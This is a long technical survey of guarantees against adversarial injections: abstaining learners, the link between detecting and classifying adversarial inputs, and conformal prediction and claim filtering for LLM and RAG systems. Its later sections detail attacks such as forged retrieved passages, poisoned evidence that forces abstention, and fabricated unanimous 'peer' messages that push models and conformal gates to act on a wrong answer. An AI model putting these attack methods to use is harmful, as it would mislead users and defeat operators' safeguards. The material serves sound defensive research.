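Learning a threshold, where inputs on either side of a cutoff get different labels, shows how abstention helps. A learner that has to predict every time can make many mistakes, because the adversary can keep choosing inputs inside the range where the cutoff might still be. A learner that abstains in that range never makes a mistake, and it rarely abstains on honest inputs. Among i honest inputs, only the two on either side of the cutoff can fall in the uncertain range left by the others. Each of the i inputs is equally likely to be the latest, so the chance of abstaining on the latest one is at most 2/i. *Adversarial Resilience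 against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) sets out this argument. Over T rounds, the expected number of abstentions on honest inputs is at most about 2 log T, or fewer than 30 in a million rounds. Correctly labelled injections can only narrow the uncertain range, so they don't raise this bound.

This cautious strategy fails for intervals, because any gap could contain a small positive interval. The learner has to risk some mistakes and learn from them. Goel and colleagues achieved this for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the learner knows the honest distribution.

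The learner measures its remaining uncertainty as the probability that k fresh honest inputs could still take every combination of labels under the rules that fit the data so far. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each label. It abstains if both labels would leave at least 60% of the current amount. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so that a mistake cuts the uncertainty to less than 60% of its current amount. Honest inputs seldom trigger an abstention, because that would require k + 1 honest inputs to be able to take every combination of labels, which the learner has already made rare. The learner starts with k = d and lowers k as the uncertainty falls. In expectation, it makes at most d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d honest inputs.

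### What it costs not to know the honest distribution

An operator usually has only the stream, with the adversary's inputs mixed in. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues gave a learner whose combined error is of order √(T log T). Heinzler found that the original algorithm could make a mistake without reducing its measure of uncertainty, and repaired the algorithm and the proof while preserving the bound.

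*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that an error of order √T is unavoidable for some classes of VC dimension 1. The proof uses a tree in which every node is a possible input. Each rule corresponds to a path from the root to a leaf, and labels the nodes on that path positive and all others negative. The VC dimension is 1 because two nodes on different branches can't both be positive, and a node can't be positive unless all its ancestors are.

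The adversary picks a random path and divides the T rounds into about √T blocks of about √T rounds each. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path, and about one in √T of these children is the next node on the path. The adversary leaves one randomly chosen block honest and injects the inputs in all the others. The blocks look exactly alike, so the learner can't tell which one is honest.

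If the learner abstains, the round was honest with probability about 1/√T, in which case the abstention counts against it. If it predicts, its best guess is negative, which is wrong with probability about 1/√T until the positive child appears, and in a constant fraction of blocks it never does. The expected penalty is therefore about 1/√T per round whatever the learner does, and about √T over T rounds. A learner that knew the honest distribution would defeat this adversary, because it could recognise the honest block and abstain without penalty in all the others.

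Edelman and Goel also gave a learner for halfspaces in the plane, which are rules that draw a straight line and label one side positive. The learner keeps a score that measures how much small groups of past examples leave other labels undetermined. It predicts only if a mistake would lower the score by a set amount, and otherwise abstains. The score can rise only a limited amount over T rounds, so the number of mistakes is also limited. The combined error is at most of order T^(2/3). Earlier work had shown that without abstention, correctly labelled poison can defeat any learner for this class unless the data lie some distance from the line.

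The table compares the growth rates, leaving out constants and, for the unknown distributions, logarithmic factors.

| Class | Honest distribution | Combined error | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | known | log T | 14 |
| VC dimension 1, hardest case | unknown | √T | 1,000 |
| Halfspaces in the plane (VC dimension 3) | known | 9 log T | 124 |
| Halfspaces in the plane | unknown | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

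Even the last figure is only 1% of the rounds, and the share shrinks as T grows. But the gap between 14 and 1,000 suggests that a trustworthy sample of ordinary inputs could be very valuable. One question Edelman and Goel left open is how large a sample would be enough.

They also left open the case of halfspaces in three or more dimensions. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) has since given a learner for every class of finite VC dimension when the honest distribution is unknown, with a matching lower bound. This result assumes an *oblivious* adversary, which cannot adapt its injections to what happens during the stream. The paper improves the bounds against adaptive adversaries only for some classes.

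### Is it easier just to detect the attack?

These results rely on simple classes, and letting a system abstain when it detects tampering may not remove that restriction. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for slightly altered inputs, a detector that works up to a given distance can be turned into a classifier that works up to half that distance, if computation is unlimited.

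Suppose that a detector works up to distance e. It labels each clean input correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance e. Tramèr used it to build a classifier that never abstains and works up to distance e/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within e/2 of the altered one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

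The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the clean original, which lies within e/2 of the altered input. The search may find a different input first, but that input is also within e/2 of the altered one, so it is at most e from the original. Within that distance, the detector correctly labels every input it accepts.

The construction has to search every input within a given distance, which is computationally intractable for a neural network, so nobody can use it to turn a good detector into a practical classifier. A fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier does. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no extra training data, and that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. This argument rests on experience rather than proof, but it makes the theorem a useful check on claims about detection.

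Of 14 published detection defences, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known in 2022. One had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that distance. The most likely explanation is weak testing, since most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Among defences with mathematical certificates, the best detector reached 37% accuracy at 8/255 and the best classifier reached 39% at 4/255, which is about the predicted factor of two in distance.

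Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that if the boundary between two classes stays fixed, enlarging the region where the classifier abstains lowers the error on attacked inputs but raises the rate of errors and abstentions on unattacked ones. This holds no matter how the designer chooses the region.

Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply directly to documents. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and even for images, the usual measure of an adversarial patch (a visible sticker) violates it. The number of changed words obeys it but, as the previous section explained, is a poor guide to whether the answer has changed. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that forged documents are hard to detect, but it gives good reason to doubt a detector whose designers have tested it only against attacks that weren't designed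 to evade it.

### Do the assumptions hold for retrieved documents?

In a RAG system, an input would be a question with its retrieved passages and a candidate answer. The label could record whether the passages support the answer. This labeling rule depends only on the text, so it stays the same no matter who wrote the passages, as PQ learning and the injection model require. But a system that learned the rule perfectly would still accept the forged biography that credits Anne Archer with Tami Lynn's song.

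The label could instead record whether the answer is true. An adversary can't change this rule either, though it can change over time, as it does for a question about who currently holds an office. The problem is now that the class is too rich, because unrelated facts can be true or false in any combination. A class that allows every combination of k such facts has a VC dimension d of at least k. With d = 1,000 and a million examples, Rejectron's bound is already about 20%. For questions about anything on the web, d could easily exceed the number of labelled examples, and the bound would then be above 100%.

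An operator could shrink the class by reducing each input to a single number, such as the model's confidence, and learning a threshold. This lowers the VC dimension to 1, but there may be no threshold that separates correct answers from wrong ones. In the ten-question example, the forged answer had a confidence of 0.90, between two correct answers at 0.92 and 0.85, so any threshold that rejects the forgery also rejects a correct answer. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule in the class can be wrong on a share η of training and test inputs, no learner can in general guarantee that errors and rejections are both below √(η/8), which is 11% for η = 10%. An adversary can increase η by supplying more forgeries that score like genuine passages.

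Needing a test batch is less of an obstacle than it looks, even though a chatbot has to answer each question as it comes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a late check is still useful, such as a daily review that flags suspicious images already let through. A RAG operator also has the corpus before any question arrives, and could look for a sudden cluster of new documents that make the same claim. This would help against an adversary who needs many documents, but not against one who forges a single passage for a single valuable question, because a guarantee of at most 1% errors in a batch of 10,000 allows up to 100 errors, and the adversary may be able to choose which.

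Feedback is a bigger problem. In the injection model, the learner sees the true label after every round, whereas users often don't know that an answer was wrong, and an operator can check only some answers. Goel and colleagues noted that their learner for a known distribution doesn't need labels for rounds when it abstains, and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* extends this to unknown distributions with oblivious injections. Both learners still need a correct label whenever they answer. If the labels come from user ratings, the adversary may be able to submit ratings too.

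Even if all of this held, the guarantees would offer little protection against forced abstention. They don't penalize abstaining on a tampered input, which makes sense when the adversary sends the whole input and nobody else is waiting for an answer. In RAG, an honest user may ask the question while the adversary supplies only a passage. An attacker who poisoned the evidence for every question could make the system abstain on all of them, and its combined error would still be zero.

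## What does a conformal guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

The guarantees in the previous section weaken as the class of possible rules grows, so they are of little use for questions that could be about anything on the web. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about the rule that connects questions to right answers. It works with any model and needs only a hundred or so labelled questions. It outputs a set of candidate answers, and its guarantee concerns *coverage*, the probability that the set contains the correct one. It does assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones, and an adversary can make that assumption false.

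### A prediction set from 99 questions

Suppose an operator wants 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions with six options, and has a calibration set of 99 questions that played no part in training the model. Each option gets a score, for which Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the option. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, then has three steps:

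1. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the 99 questions. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, put every option with a score of at most 0.85 into the prediction set. These are the options with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives one option a probability of 0.90, the set contains only that option, but if it gives two options 0.55 and 0.30, the set contains both. To find the threshold for n calibration questions and a tolerated miss rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Here n = 99 and α = 0.1, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. With only eight calibration questions, the position would be nine, but there would be only eight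 scores, so the set would have to include every option.

The proof of coverage ranks the score of the new question's correct answer among the other 99 scores. This score exists even though the operator doesn't know it. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, every order of their scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The proof uses exchangeability only in this step.

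If the new score has rank 90 or less, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score and the set contains the correct answer. If it has rank 91 or more, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, and the set omits the correct answer. The coverage is therefore 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the general form of this argument, in which coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

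The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger prediction sets. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the questions are drawn independently from one distribution, coverage on future questions varies across calibration sets of 99 questions with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

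Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. If someone forges the evidence for a new question, that question is not exchangeable with 99 ordinary ones, because the forger chose the text for its effect on that question. The new question's score could rank 100th out of 100 every time.

### From a prediction set to a decision

The simplest way to turn a prediction set into a decision is to answer when it contains exactly one option and abstain otherwise. It is tempting to conclude that 90% of the answers will then be right, but they may not be. Here is how 100 questions could divide:

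| Prediction set | Questions | Set contains the right answer | Set misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option (answer) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Several options (abstain) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but 10 of the 60 answers are wrong, which is one in six. This division is extreme but not perverse, since larger sets have more chances to include the right answer and a set with all six options can't miss. In general, the guarantee limits selective risk only to

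selective risk ≤ α ÷ answer rate

If a system answers 20% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong, and if it answers 10% or fewer, all of them could be. A persuasive forgery pushes the system towards this worst case because it tends to produce a set with a single, wrong option.

Another approach is to calibrate the threshold on the error itself. In the *conformal abstention* of Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, the model gives a main answer and then ten more, sampled with some randomness. The confidence score is the number of samples that agree with the main answer, by the model's own judgement. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold, which is the lowest one that satisfies

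(wrong answers let through in calibration + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The calculation also allows for a wrong answer to the new question, which would make ten out of 100.

We can see why this works by supposing that the operator could label the new question too, and chose the lowest threshold that let through at most 10 wrong answers among all 100 questions. By exchangeability, the probability that the new question is one of those wrong answers would be at most 10%. The real threshold is at least as strict, because it lets through at most nine wrong answers among the 99 labeled questions, and so at most 10 among all 100. A stricter threshold can only turn wrong answers into abstentions, so the probability of a wrong answer to the new question stays at or below 10%.

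This probability again counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, so one answer in six could still be wrong at an answer rate of 60%. Calibrating selective risk directly is harder because it can rise as well as fall when the threshold gets stricter, so the argument about stricter thresholds fails. In the ten-question example from the first section, selective risk is 33% at a threshold of 0.70, 20% at 0.80, 25% at 0.85 and 33% at 0.90. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search may fail to find a threshold that meets its target for the same reason.

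They tested conformal abstention with Google's Gemini Pro on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw that person during the day. The target was 10%, and the calibration set had 3,200 questions. The last column divides the wrong answers by the answer rate.

| Confidence score | Wrong answers, % of all questions | Abstention, % | Wrong answers, % of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
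| Number of samples that agree | 6.5 | 11.2 | 7.3 |
| Model's estimate of that number | 8.2 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 8.4 | 21.9 | 10.8 |

All three scores met the target, but more than 10% of the answers were wrong with the third. The measurements are somewhat uncertain because Gemini itself judged whether each response matched the reference answer. A manual check of 100 examples supports only the claim that the measured error rate is, in expectation, at most five points too low.

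Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between samples cannot reveal when a model is completely confident in a wrong answer. Calibration accounts for the usual number of these errors, but not for extra ones that an adversary creates, for instance with a forged passage that all ten samples repeat.

### An average over which questions?

The coverage guaranteed above is *marginal*, which means it is an average over all questions. *Conditional* coverage would hold for each question or kind of question. Suppose that 80% of questions are about famous singers and 20% are about obscure ones. If coverage is 97% on the first group and 62% on the second, the average is 90%, so the guarantee holds. But coverage is 62% for a user who asks only about obscure singers, or for an operator whose adversary sends only those questions.

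No method can guarantee exact conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from this known result. The calibration set rarely contains another copy of a given question, so it offers no direct evidence of the miss rate on that question. A common compromise is to calibrate each group of questions separately, which gives 90% coverage within each group as long as its questions are exchangeable. This would help the user who asks about obscure singers, but it requires labelled examples for every group and would not stop an adversary from looking for weak spots within one.

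### How much coverage can a shift cost?

Exchangeability rarely holds exactly, even without an adversary. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the damage. If the examples are independent, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (2 ÷ (n + 1)) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration example i and that of the new question. With 99 calibration questions all at a distance of 0.02, coverage is at least 86%. At a distance of 0.10 the floor is 70%, and at 0.30 it is 31%. Beyond about 0.45 it drops below zero, and the bound is then empty.

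A simpler bound is better when all the calibration questions share one distribution and only the new question comes from another. Coverage then falls by at most the distance between the two distributions, because no event's probability can change by more than that. The 2022 bound is more useful when data drift gradually, so that every example comes from a slightly different distribution. One version of it also gives more weight to recent or otherwise more relevant examples.

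Barber and colleagues illustrated drift with 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a coverage target of 90%, standard conformal prediction reached 85.2%. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage rose to 89.9%. When they instead kept the original order and gave recent records more weight, coverage was 89.0%.

These bounds are less reassuring against an adversary. Suppose someone tampers with a random 5% of questions, and the rest resemble the calibration set. The distance is then at most 0.05, so coverage over the whole stream is at least 85%. Yet coverage on the tampered questions could be zero, because 90% coverage on the other 95% of questions is enough to give 85.5% overall.

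The operator usually can't calculate the distance either. Lin and colleagues note that estimating it would require the correct answers to the new questions, which the operator doesn't have. Weighting the calibration examples by similarity requires some idea of how the new data differ, but a forged passage can look much like a genuine one. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningless when the distance is very large. If the new question comes from a distribution unlike anything in the calibration set, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

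An ordinary change of subject can push coverage below its target. Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 open models on one subject of a multiple-choice benchmark and tested them on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of its 17 subjects. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half the pairs missed it. The models are old (the Llama-2 series is typical), and newer ones may have more uniform scores across subjects, but the test did not include an adversary.

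### Removing claims instead of whole answers

A long answer can be partly right, and abstaining on all of it would discard the correct part. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore introduced *conformal factuality*, which breaks an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those that score too low. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is correct.

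Suppose an answer contains four claims, with scores of 0.95 (right), 0.80 (right), 0.60 (wrong) and 0.40 (right). If the system keeps only claims that score above a threshold, the lowest threshold that leaves no errors is 0.60, which also removes the correct claim at 0.40. The operator finds this lowest safe threshold for each of the 99 calibration answers and uses the 90th smallest threshold for all future answers. The proof applies the rank argument to safe thresholds instead of scores.

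If the wrong claim had scored 0.97, the only safe threshold would have removed every claim. The method counts an empty answer as correct, so every calibration answer has a safe threshold and the filter can always fall back on complete abstention. With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of answers without errors from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on search-engine questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. However, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, object that the guarantee is only marginal and that an imperfect score can lead the filter to delete many accurate and valuable claims. They propose changes to address both problems.

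"Correct" here means that a chosen reference supports the claim. If the reference is an independent answer key, "correct" is close to "true". In a RAG system the obvious reference is the retrieved text, and then the guarantee covers only whether that text supports the claim, which may still be false.

The same limit applies to filtering passages before the model reads them. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) calibrated a relevance threshold to keep a chosen share of the relevant snippets. The filter met its targets on two document collections, with different topics for calibration and testing. On one collection, filtering with a 95% target removed 22% of the retrieved text and raised a measure of answer quality from 0.69 to 0.72. This shows that conformal methods can work well in RAG when exchangeability roughly holds.

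### Testing the filter on RAG

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of conformal factuality in RAG. They gave each model a reference text sufficient to answer the question, so that retrieval errors would not affect the results. The tasks were biographies with the person's Wikipedia page, mathematics problems with generated background notes, and search-engine questions with a passage containing the answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano split each answer into claims and labelled each claim by whether the reference supported it. Some of the scores for the claims came from language models asked for their confidence, and others from much smaller *entailment models*, which estimate whether one text follows from another.

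The labels are a weak point. They come from gpt-5-nano, which agreed with two graduate students on 76.5% and 77.0% of 200 claims. The students agreed with each other on only 73.0%, so the model was no worse than a person. Still, a target of 90% factuality means 90% as judged by a model that people often disagree with.

Chen and colleagues' first robustness test changed only the calibration data. One calibration set came from the same model and task as the test answers, and the other was 50 claims that GPT-4 wrote for Mohri and Hashimoto's study. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below its target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some entailment scores kept factuality on target with Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many true claims, and they did worse with Llama-3.2-3B. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, so differences in labelling may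 explain part of the gap. Even so, an operator who upgrades the model and keeps the old threshold can no longer rely on the guarantee.

In the second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the factual claims for each test question with plausible errors, called distractors. They kept a distractor only if gpt-5-nano judged that it could have made the error itself. They added no distractors to the calibration data. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of distractors rose, and on mathematics it dropped rapidly even at 10%. The measure is strict because one false claim that gets through the filter makes the whole answer count as wrong. Setting a very high target could recover some of the loss, but the filter then deleted many more true claims.

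This test is easier than a poisoned corpus in one way, because the distractors were in the answer and the reference text remained true, so the scorer could compare each false claim with good evidence. A forged passage would support the false claim. The test is also harder in one way, because it puts the false claims directly into the answer, whereas a forger has to get the model to repeat them.

Studies have not settled which score is most robust. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, an earlier study that also inserted hallucinated claims, found that confidence scores from a model with access to the reference were generally the most robust. Entailment scores, however, let through the smallest share of false claims. Chen and colleagues found that entailment scores matched or beat model confidence on biographies with less than a hundredth of the computation, but neither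 kind was reliably robust to distractors.

An operator who expects distractors can add some to the calibration set. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims, calibrating with 10% distractors left factuality far below its target. Calibrating with 25% restored factuality to the target, and 50% was more cautious. But an adversary can choose the rate after the operator has calibrated. Adding distractors also made the threshold stricter, which left far more answers completely empty, most severely on mathematics.

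Empty answers are a problem at strict targets even without distractors, and they are easy to miss because they count as factual under the usual measure. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are empty and half of the other 40 contain an error. Factuality is then 80%, although only half of the answers that contain any text are free of errors. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that are not empty and the factuality of those alone. An adversary who wants silence is trying to produce empty answers, and a threshold calibrated for heavy tampering also deletes claims from answers that nobody has tampered with.

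## What happens to a conformal guarantee when an attacker writes part of the context?

Hu and Su set thresholds for 90% coverage using language models that answered multiple-choice questions on their own. They then tested the same models on more questions from the same collection. The only change was an added, fabricated conversation in which six "peers" all chose the same wrong option, and coverage fell to 74%.

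### Six peers and one wrong answer

The four main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Hu and Su split the data in half at random 2,000 times. Each time, they used the models' solo scores on one half to set the threshold and measured coverage on the other half. The score was again 1 minus an option's probability.

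Each peer contributed one line, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)", and gave no reason.

| Peers | Coverage, target 90% | Coverage, target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All wrong | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All right | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Coverage fell only when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. Giving one peer a title such as "committee chair" made almost no difference. At a 99% coverage target the loss disappeared, but only because the prediction sets contained nearly every option. Across six models and seven types of task, coverage was 69.8% when the peers were unanimously wrong, so the result doesn't depend on the two original question sets.

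### Counting what crosses the threshold

Hu and Su call the cause a *score-mechanism shift*. The mix of questions stays the same, but the model scores a given question differently because the context has changed. The loss in coverage equals the share of cases in which the right answer leaves the prediction set, minus the share in which it enters.

In one run of the experiment, about 901 of every 1,000 solo prediction sets contained the right answer, with each set coming from one model answering one question. The peers removed the right answer from 198 sets (19.8% of all cases) and added it to 32 others (3.2%). That left 735 sets with the right answer, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points to 73.5%. With mixed peers, 2.0% of sets lost the right answer and 6.1% gained it, so coverage rose.

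Peers that give wrong answers can bring the right answer into the prediction set when the model was already confidently wrong. They draw probability away from the model's own mistake, and some of it can go to the right option.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any score and any change of context. It is also more exact than the bounds of Barber and colleagues, but an operator can't calculate either share without knowing the right answers to the attacked questions.

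### The questions just inside the threshold

For their other main results, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the average as one system, the *pooled predictor*. Its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. They ranked the questions by the probability the pool assigned to the right answer before any peers appeared, and found that the loss was very uneven across the ranking.

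| Questions, from least to most confident | Coverage, no peers | Coverage, all peers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Top 30% | 100.0% | 97.3% |

Coverage in the lowest tenth was already low. The next tenth lies just inside the threshold, where a small drop in probability is enough to remove the right answer, and coverage there fell from 87% to 47%. These figures are imprecise because the pooled results rest on 300 questions, which leaves only about 15 in a tenth of each test half. Coverage in this band had a standard deviation of about 20 points across splits. Still, each of the four models lost coverage in its own band, from 10 points for Mistral to 51 for Qwen.

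An attacker can't reproduce this ranking without the answer key, but can still find vulnerable questions. Hu and Su simulated attackers who chose a tenth of the questions to attack without knowing any right answers. One queried the system beforehand and picked the questions on which it was least confident, which cut coverage on them from 92.2% to 51.9%. Another saw only the prediction sets and picked the questions with the largest ones, which lowered coverage by 37.9 points. A third never queried the system and ranked the questions with a separate model, which lowered coverage by 36.4 points. Attacking a random tenth lowered it by 14.3 points.

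When an attack lowers coverage by 40 points on a tenth of the questions, overall coverage falls by only about 4 points; measured coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator could easily attribute that drop to chance, since coverage without any attack had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across splits. Attacking every question lowered coverage to 76%. Hu and Su describe this result as reassuring, but an operator who had promised 90% and could check the answers ought to notice a drop that large.

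### Acting on a single wrong option

The attack also undermines a rule for deciding when a system may act without asking a human. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models debate a question, then averaged the models' stated probabilities. The system acted if the conformal set contained only one option and otherwise asked a human. In 586 cases, all three models ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer. The set contained more than one option in 81.9% of these cases, so they would have gone to a human. The rule would also have sent a human 31.9% of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer.

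In Hu and Su's version, the pooled predictor kept any option with a probability of at least 0.103 in its set. Suppose the pooled probability is 0.60 for the right option and 0.30 for a wrong one. Both stay in the set, so the system refers the question to a human. If the peers shift these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.90, only the wrong option remains, and the system acts on it.

This happened in 12.1% of the cases where the peers turned the pool's top answer from right to wrong. The rate was 28.7% for Qwen2.5-7B alone, 0.2% for Gemma, and 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested. Qwen2.5-32B had also been the most confident model before the peers appeared, giving the right answer an average probability of 0.88. Its overall coverage fell to 63.0%, and coverage just inside its threshold fell from 87.2% to 30.3%.

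Averaging several models helps because a single model can keep the right answer in the set. If three models give that answer no probability and the fourth gives it 0.42, the average is 0.105, just enough to include it. But all four models read the same fabricated conversation, and their probabilities tended to move together. In the band just inside the threshold, the average lost more coverage than three of the four models did individually.

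The 12.1% also understates the damage. Without peers, the pool acted on 44.6% of questions, but under attack it acted on only 9.2%, or about 14 questions in a test half of 150. A typical half had 64 questions on which the top answer had turned wrong, and 12.1% of those is about eight. By this rough calculation, more than half of the remaining actions followed the attacker. The same messages forced answers on a few questions and abstentions on many more.

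However, this did not test Wang and colleagues' full system, which used a separate threshold for each round of debate. They calibrated those thresholds on models that had already read one another's answers, so the thresholds allowed for errors caused by honest peers. Hu and Su calibrated their threshold on models that had not read any peer's answers. Fabricated messages would break exchangeability in both systems, but the damage could differ.

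### Can recalibration repair the guarantee?

*Weighted conformal prediction* is the usual correction when the mix of questions changes. It gives each calibration question x the weight

w(x) = p_test(x) ÷ p_cal(x)

where the two probabilities are how common x is in use and in the calibration data. If obscure singers come up twice as often in use, calibration questions about them count double. Here the mix of questions hasn't changed, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays where it was. An operator could count the conversation as part of x, but no calibration example contains a fabricated conversation, so there is nothing to give more weight to. Hu and Su add that an attacker can rewrite the messages after seeing any estimate of the weights, so there is no fixed p_test to estimate.

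Separate thresholds for each model help only partly. The table shows the results with unanimous wrong peers and a 90% target.

| Model | Switched to the peers' wrong answer | Average drop in the right answer's probability | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.2% | 0.15 | 90.6% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.2% | 0.23 | 68.4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 0.38 | 99.3% | 72% |
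| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 0.75 | 37.5% | 61% |

Llama's coverage appeared unaffected by the attack under the shared threshold, which kept any option with a probability above about 0.0004. The threshold was that low because the other three models often gave right answers almost no probability, even without peers. Llama rarely did, so the peers could halve its confidence without pushing any option below the threshold. With its own threshold, which was more than 30 times higher, Llama's coverage under attack was 72%. Separate thresholds corrected this distortion and raised Qwen's coverage, but three of the four models still missed the target by at least 16 points.

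The table also suggests that an operator has to test models under peer pressure to find out which ones withstand it. Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident when alone, but the peers moved Qwen five times as far. Across six models, the rate of switching under pressure predicted the ranking by coverage fairly well, while solo confidence and accuracy did not. Six models are too few, however, to establish what rate of switching would be safe.

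The third repair is to calibrate on attacked questions, which makes calibration and test data exchangeable again. Coverage returned to 90.0% overall and recovered to 83.9% in the vulnerable band. But this repair lowers the threshold for including an option from 0.103 to 0.009, which enlarged the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. With a threshold calibrated on clean questions, the pool acted on 44.6% of questions without an attack and 9.2% under attack. Recalibrating reduced this to 3.6%, so most of the fall comes from the attack itself, but the repaired system automates very little.

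The operator also has to know what attack to prepare for. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) analyses this problem for small numerical changes to a classifier's inputs. If the operator calibrates with an attack of a given strength, coverage stays close to its target only for a limited range of real attack strengths. Calibrating with a stronger attack moves that range upwards but does not widen it. Fabricated messages have no single measure of strength, so it is even less clear what an operator should calibrate against.

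Setting the coverage target at 95% has a similar drawback. The pool acted on the attacker's answer for 1.9% of flipped questions, down from 12.1%, but it then acted on only 2.6% of attacked questions. Coverage in the vulnerable band was still 21 points below the new target.

### Would larger models and open questions change the result?

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found that wrong peers sway models less often on multiple-choice questions, where the peers need only name a letter, than on questions that models answer in their own words. They tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and counted how often four wrong peers made a model abandon a right answer for theirs. The rate was 22.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 54.8% on hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA,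 which asks for short factual answers in the model's own words. Model size did not predict the rate. Models did much better on subjects they knew well, and worst where they could not check the answer, as with a date or a number.

Other studies found weaker effects. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that seven unanimous wrong peers swayed 12 open models in only 13.3% of cases on average, and in 6.7% when the models reasoned step by step. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, used the same four main models as Hu and Su and found that six wrong peers overturned 63.9% of right answers. Reasoning lowered this to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the models, questions and prompts. Reasoning seems to reduce the effect but not remove it, which matters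 because many current systems reason before they answer.

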